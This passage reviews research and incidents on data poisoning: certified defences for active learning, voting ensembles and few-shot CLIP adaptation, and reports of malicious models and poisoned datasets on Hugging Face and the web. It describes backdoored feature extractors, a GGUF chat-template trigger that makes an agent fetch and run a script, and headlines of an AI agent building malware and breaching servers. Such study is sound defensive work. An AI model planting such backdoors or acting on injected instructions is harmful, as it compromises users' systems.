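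Balcan and colleagues extended their method to active learning from a pool of $m$ examples. The learner goes through the pool in order and requests a label only if the remaining candidate classifiers disagree on the example. It eliminates a candidate once that candidate has made more than $\eta m$ mistakes, since the true classifier can't make more than that. At the end, the learner is certain about every input on which the remaining candidates agree. This method gives the same guarantee as the version that uses every label, for a level $\eta$ that the user chooses in advance.

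With a pool of 50,000 and $\eta$ set to 1%, a candidate must make more than 500 mistakes before the learner can eliminate it. A user with a budget of 500 labels therefore could not eliminate any candidates. With $\eta$ at 0.1%, the first elimination could come after 51 labels.

This problem affects any learner whose requests an attacker can predict. The attacker can arrange for the first $\eta m$ requests to fall on corrupted examples, so that the learner gets no honest label from them. Müller and Böttinger's attack came close to this, since it used up most or all of the labelling budget.

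Balcan and colleagues have a second result for an attacker who corrupts the pool in advance without knowing the learner's random choices. The number of labels then doesn't depend on the size of the pool. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner needs this fraction of the labels that an ordinary learner would need:

$$\theta\,(\eta + \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the sampling error the user will accept. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ measures how quickly disagreements spread as the learner considers classifiers further from the true one. If $\theta$ is 10 and $\eta + \epsilon$ is 1%, the learner needs about a tenth of the labels. If $\eta + \epsilon$ is 10%, it needs all of them. For linear classifiers on evenly spread data with $d$ features, $\theta$ can be as high as $\pi\sqrt{d}$, or about 31 for 100 features. The saving could then disappear when $\eta + \epsilon$ is around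 3%.

### Any number of correctly labelled examples

An attacker who always leaves the labels correct is easier to handle in theory. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, builds on 2023 work by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty and sets no limit on how many correctly labelled examples the attacker can add to a stream. The learner may abstain when unsure. It is penalized for wrong predictions on any example, but for abstentions only on genuine ones. Because every label is true, each one can only rule out wrong candidates, so the attacker can slow the learner down but not mislead it permanently. The linear-classifier experiments above also reached a good boundary after a delay.

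Noise makes this harder, since one unexpected label no longer proves a candidate wrong. Heinzler proves error guarantees with noisy labels, but only for classifiers that split a line at a single point. In both settings, the learner sees a label for every example after predicting it, with no limit on the number of labels, so the theory doesn't cover an attacker who wants to use up a labelling budget.

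### Certification by voting

The guarantees so far depend on a set of candidate classifiers that the learner can search. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method that works with any model, including a deep network. The user splits the labelled data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

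If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the number of model votes that an attacker can change without changing the result is at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + t_{c'}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 otherwise. We divide by two because a model that switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two.

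Suppose 30 of 50 models vote "dog", 12 vote "cat", and the other 8 vote for other classes. If nine models switch from dog to cat, the vote is tied at 21 each. The prediction can therefore survive nine changed votes if ties go to dog, but only eight if ties go to cat.

The result can withstand eight or nine added or removed examples, depending on the tie rule. Changing an example's content can move it to another part, which counts as one removal and one addition, so only four such changes are safe under either rule. A false label counts only once if the rule for splitting the data ignores labels.

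With 500 labels, each of the 50 models gets only 10 examples. If there are ten classes of equal size, the chance that a model gets no examples of a given class is about 36% ($0.98^{50}$). A typical model would therefore have no examples of three or four of the ten classes, and would misclassify every input from those classes. Such weak models are unlikely to produce a vote as clear as 30 to 12.

When the task is hard, even a large dataset gives only modest guarantees. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

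Better voting schemes may not help small datasets much. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to be accurate, no method can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples among $N$, and they prove this in several cases. If a task needs 50 clean labels, a project with 500 labels could tolerate at most about 10 poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Voting is already close to that limit, since ten models trained on 50 examples each could withstand four or five changed votes if they all agreed. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* describes a method that gives each model more data by letting the parts of the dataset overlap, but one poisoned example can then affect several models.

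The standard calculation is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single bad example can always change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3, ties go to the winner, and changing any model's vote takes at least five false labels. The attacker has to change three votes to change the result. The standard method assumes this could take only three false labels, so it certifies the result against two. But it takes at least 15, so the result is safe against 14.

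On CIFAR-10, ten parts analysed this way could withstand up to 26.5% more false labels, at the median, than 1,000 parts under the standard method. This is encouraging for small projects, because dividing 500 labels into ten parts would leave 50 for each model. However, the method covers only false labels, not altered images, and the exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width.

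### Certificates for few-shot adaptation

Few-shot classification adapts a pre-trained model using a few labelled examples per class, called the support set. An attacker who alters some of these examples can greatly reduce the model's accuracy, even if most of the support set is clean. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called ASP, which makes small changes to support images so that the adapted model misclassifies new ones.

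The LeFCert defence keeps all the labelled examples together instead of splitting them among models. It measures the distance between the features of a test image and those of each support image in a class. It discards the largest and smallest distances and adds up the rest, so extreme examples have little influence. An earlier method, *FCert* (2024), works in the same way, but LeFCert also uses the distance to the features of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", which the user writes and the attacker can't alter.

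Suppose each class has ten support images, and the user discards the four smallest and four largest distances, leaving the fifth and sixth smallest. If the attacker alters three dog images, the worst they can do is make the three closest ones very distant, which moves the eighth and ninth smallest of the original distances into the middle places. For each way of dividing the three alterations among the classes, the user can calculate the worst case for "dog" and the best case for every other class. If "dog" always has the lowest total, no attack on three images can change the prediction.

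Lai and colleagues tested this using CLIP and 50 labelled images, ten from each of five classes. The table shows the share of test photographs from Tiered-ImageNet that each method both classified correctly and could certify.

| Method | No poison | 1 altered | 3 altered | 5 altered | 7 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 82% | 76% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Voting between separate models | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
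| *FCert* | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| LeFCert-LD (small changes only) | 96% | 94% | 74% | 62% | 48% |

With three altered images, LeFCert also certified 96% of test images on CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, and 84% on a set of bird species. Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so the difference between 92% and 70% is 11 images.

The first four methods drop to zero at five altered images because the attacker could put all five in one class and control half of it. With 50 images per class, the same would happen at 25. These methods therefore do best when the classes have equal numbers of labels, which uncertainty sampling doesn't ensure.

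Much of LeFCert's advantage over FCert comes from the text, since the two methods are identical without it. Zero-shot classification with CLIP relies on text alone, so poisoning the support set can't affect it. Lai and colleagues didn't compare LeFCert with this option, so it is unclear how much the 50 labels add when an attacker may have altered some of them.

LeFCert-LD can certify results beyond five altered images because it assumes that the attacker makes only tiny changes. The square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes can be at most 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, and the attacker spreads the changes evenly over a 224 by 224 image, each colour value changes by less than a tenth of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The feature-collision attacks in the benchmark above changed pixels by up to 8 steps, so this certificate wouldn't cover them. It also took about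 an hour to compute, compared with five seconds for basic LeFCert.

### Where the assumptions fail

The certificates for voting and few-shot adaptation assume a limit on the number of altered examples in the labelled set. An attacker on active learning instead alters the unlabelled pool, and the selection step can choose a disproportionate share of poisoned examples. ALA's images, for example, received about 45 of the first 100 labels. No certificate described here would cover that share.

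A certificate against nine changes to the labelled set doesn't protect against nine planted images in the pool. Once an annotator labels even one planted image, the retrained model may select different examples in every later round, and the final labelled set could then differ from the clean one in hundreds of places.

Voting could avoid this if the user split the pool first and ran a separate active learner on each part, with its own seeds and its own share of the budget. A planted image could then affect only one learner and its vote, as long as the annotator labelled each image the same way regardless of the others. None of these papers tests this arrangement, and 50 learners would still get only 10 labels each. Verified seeds might help, because the user could give them to every learner. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting certificates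 to datasets in which the user knows that some of the data is clean.

Most of the proofs also assume that the pre-trained model is clean. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting certificates cover backdoors too, but only if the trigger doesn't work on a model trained on clean data. With a compromised extractor, the trigger works even if the rest of the training data is clean. If all 50 models use the same extractor, they could all vote for the attacker's class when a picture contains the trigger, and the user would get the strongest possible certificate for a wrong answer. LeFCert has the same weakness, because it certifies only that changes to the support set can't alter the prediction.

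The guarantee from Balcan and colleagues is about correctness, but it also fails here because it assumes that some classifier in the learner's set is always right. If the extractor gives a triggered image the same features as a genuine image with a different true label, no head can classify both correctly.

A user could instead train several models on all 500 labels, each using an extractor from a different publisher, and have them vote. One compromised extractor would then control only one vote. By the same formula, a unanimous vote of five models could withstand two compromised extractors. But any poison in the shared labels would still reach all five models. The extractors would also have to fail independently, which is doubtful if their publishers all trained them on the same poisoned web pages.

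## Evidence from deployed systems and practitioners

News reports use "poisoned model" to mean a file that runs malicious code when somebody loads it, a model with a learned backdoor in its weights, or a model trained on data that an attacker planted. Malicious files turn up regularly. There are a few documented cases of planted training data, and apparently none of an attacker using a learned backdoor against real users.

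### Model files that run malicious code

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing pre-trained models, has more than three million public model repositories. Many of them use pickle, a Python file format that contains instructions for rebuilding a model. Those instructions can include commands, so loading the file can run a program the uploader chose, even if the model's weights are ordinary or missing.

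*Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (Goodin, 2024) reported that the security company JFrog had found roughly 100 uploads that performed hidden actions when loaded. About a fifth of them gave someone remote access to the user's computer, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, but many may have been tests by security researchers. In February 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs found two more models with malicious code that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged as unsafe. heise online described the one examined as apparently a proof of concept. ReversingLabs explains that Hugging Face's own pickle scanner looks for functions on a blacklist. Researchers at another company had already found dangerous functions that were not on it.

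Counts of malicious models vary widely because they measure different things. *4M Models Scanned*, by the security company Protect AI, reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. But Protect AI flags any code that could run, whatever its purpose. JFrog (2025) examined the models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. It also reported 25 malicious models that no other scanner had caught. JFrog was promoting its own scanner at the time, so it had an interest in showing that the others were inaccurate.

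The newest count is much smaller. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, but Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so the number of victims may be lower than the 2,400+ in the title.

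| Date | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Uploads that did something hidden when loaded (JFrog) | About 100 |
| March 2025 | Malicious models that no other scanner had caught (JFrog) | 25 |
| April 2025 | Models with any unsafe or suspicious finding (Protect AI) | 51,700 |
| November 2026 | Malicious GGUF models still online (Düzgün) | 5 |

Some incidents on Hugging Face hardly involve a model. In May 2026, an attacker copied the description of an OpenAI privacy tool and told users to run a script that installed password-stealing malware. The page showed 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the researchers who found it thought this figure was almost certainly inflated. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) lists six more repositories with a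 similar script.

In late November 2026, JFrog found a fake language model that stole login details, followed five hours later by another that had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Days later, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, attackers created at least 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that led visitors to malware disguised as game cheats, so people could become victims without loading a model.

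A malicious dataset can also do harm without being used for training, by exploiting the software that processes it. In July 2026, intruders used one to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then stole credentials and reached several internal clusters. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. But an intruder who could alter public models could put backdoors into feature extractors that thousands of people use.

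### Backdoors in the weights

One attack that Düzgün found looks very much like a learned backdoor but is in a GGUF file's chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. In one attacker's models, a trigger phrase in the user's message makes the template add a hidden instruction for an agent to download and run a script. Without the phrase, the model answers normally. Replacing the template removes the attack completely because the weights are clean. It would not remove a *BadEncoder* backdoor, where the malicious behaviour is in the weights.

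There seems to be no public report of anyone attacking real users with a backdoor trained into a model's weights, although such backdoors work well in the laboratory. The usual file scanners would miss one because they look for code. Safetensors, a safer alternative to pickle, stores only arrays of numbers, but those numbers can still contain a learned backdoor. Some scanners now look for backdoors built into a network's structure, but an attacker who changes only the weights doesn't alter the structure.

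Attackers have had ways to distribute such a model. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that researchers at HiddenLayer showed how to impersonate the service that automatically converts models on Hugging Face to Safetensors. An attacker could have impersonated the service to replace other people's models.

Learned backdoors would be much harder to count than malware, whose code an investigator can read to see what it does. The DECREE scanner wrongly flagged two of 111 clean extractors. At that rate, scanning 10,000 clean public extractors would produce about 180 false alarms to investigate.

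### Training data poisoned at its source

NIST lists three real cases of poisoning. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and took it down within 24 hours because users had corrupted it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, which caused that family to be misclassified.

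All three systems kept learning from new data after their release, as an active learner on a stream does. NIST doesn't mention a selection step in any of them, so these cases show that outsiders have poisoned systems that learn from new data, but not that anyone has exploited an acquisition function.

Poisoning the data used to train a public feature extractor would be cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied datasets that are too large to distribute as files. The publisher instead provides a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each image, and users download the images themselves. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses.

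An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% (about 40,000) of the roughly 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and tracked who requested the images, without serving any poisoned data. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose images whose captions already mention the desired class. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using images whose domains would cost at most $1,000 in total. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, the trained model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

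This also matters for anyone who takes seed labels from such a list. If an attacker replaces a picture of one person with a picture of another, the old name stays attached, so the attacker gets a false label without access to the labelling process. Images that go into an unlabelled pool are less exposed, since the annotator labels whatever the user downloaded.

The other attack from Carlini and colleagues targets Wikipedia, which many language models train on. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots, and a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could time edits to each one. The researchers estimated from past edits that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages, depending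 on the language. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack. In a set of 3.3 million images, only one domain had both a new owner and different images, and it was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with altered images and found nothing malicious. The first search was fairly thorough for its dataset, but the second could easily have missed a small attack.

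### What has been fixed

Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, so a downloader can discard any image that has changed. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they saw. But three large datasets published after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

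Checking hashes can also discard a lot of good data, and no one has observed the attack it guards against in use. Of the 3.3 million images in the older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Many websites had only resized or re-encoded their pictures. A user who checked hashes would therefore lose about 62% of the available images.

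Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia's articles be taken in random order or that snapshots be released after a delay. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the procedure.

### What practitioners worry about and check

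Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Twenty-five said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and poisoning was the attack they most often named as the greatest threat. These answers reflect the organisations' concerns rather than attacks they had experienced, and they predate nearly all the incidents above.

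Downloads are better evidence of how careful people are. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked models on Hugging Face with at least 1,000 downloads a month over about two years. Downloads of pickle models were still rising, and 21% of the models existed only in that format, so users couldn't simply choose a safer file. These included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, and more than 500 came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

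Warnings may not help much when so many are wrong. If 96% of the "unsafe" labels are false alarms, a user has to investigate about 25 on average to find one real threat. Another 28,000 models carried a "suspicious" label in March 2025, including one with three million downloads a month. JFrog argues that users learn to ignore such labels. This seems likely, but JFrog did not measure it.

People also skip available checks. Two older face datasets already included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. One of those two scripts required the user to run the check separately.

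There is even less evidence about how customers check the labels they buy. The SageMaker test measured how paid annotators responded to triggered images, not whether an ordinary customer would have inspected the results.

### Official guidance

NIST's taxonomy, voluntary guidance published in March 2025, describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. It also calls attacks on single targets "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and suggests countering them by restricting access to training data, cleaning the data and recording where it came from. For data downloaded from the web, it recommends the hash checks that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

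NIST warns that a backdoor in a pre-trained model can survive fine-tuning. It says ordinary scans of model files can help with some supply-chain risks, but finding poisoned weights will take new methods. Until those exist, it advises developers to treat a model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its output could do. For a classifier that blocks malware, this might mean keeping a second check that doesn't use the same feature extractor.

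The chapter on poisoning doesn't discuss active learning. Its closest topic is semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and an attacker can poison the unlabelled ones. The chapter on privacy mentions active learning as a way for an attacker to copy a model with fewer queries. The guidance gives small projects good advice about what they download, but doesn't explain how an acquisition function can concentrate poisoned examples in the labelled set.

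### Why the lack of reports proves little

There seems to be no publicly documented attack on a deployed active learning system. How much that should reassure anyone depends on how often an attack would become public. Suppose there have been $k$ attacks, and each has an independent chance $d$ of being noticed, recognised as poisoning and published. The probability of seeing no reports is

$$(1-d)^k$$

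If each attack had a 50% chance of being reported, the chance of seeing no reports after five attacks would be only about 3%. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of seeing no reports would still be about 61% after 50 attacks.

The true value of $d$ is probably low. A successful backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged, and a single misclassified file looks like an ordinary mistake. To confirm suspected poisoning, a company would need to have kept the images, the labels and a record of why the learner selected each image. It would then have to admit the problem publicly. Outsiders often can't tell whether a product uses active learning at all.

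But this doesn't mean hidden attacks are common. If nobody had ever tried one, there would be no reports either. Most criminals also have easier options, since a fake model that steals passwords can deliver them within hours, while a poisoner has to wait for the victim to select the examples, label them and retrain. Spammers and malware writers have a stronger motive because they have to get past classifiers every day, and the Gmail case shows that some of them will send millions of messages to try to retrain a classifier.
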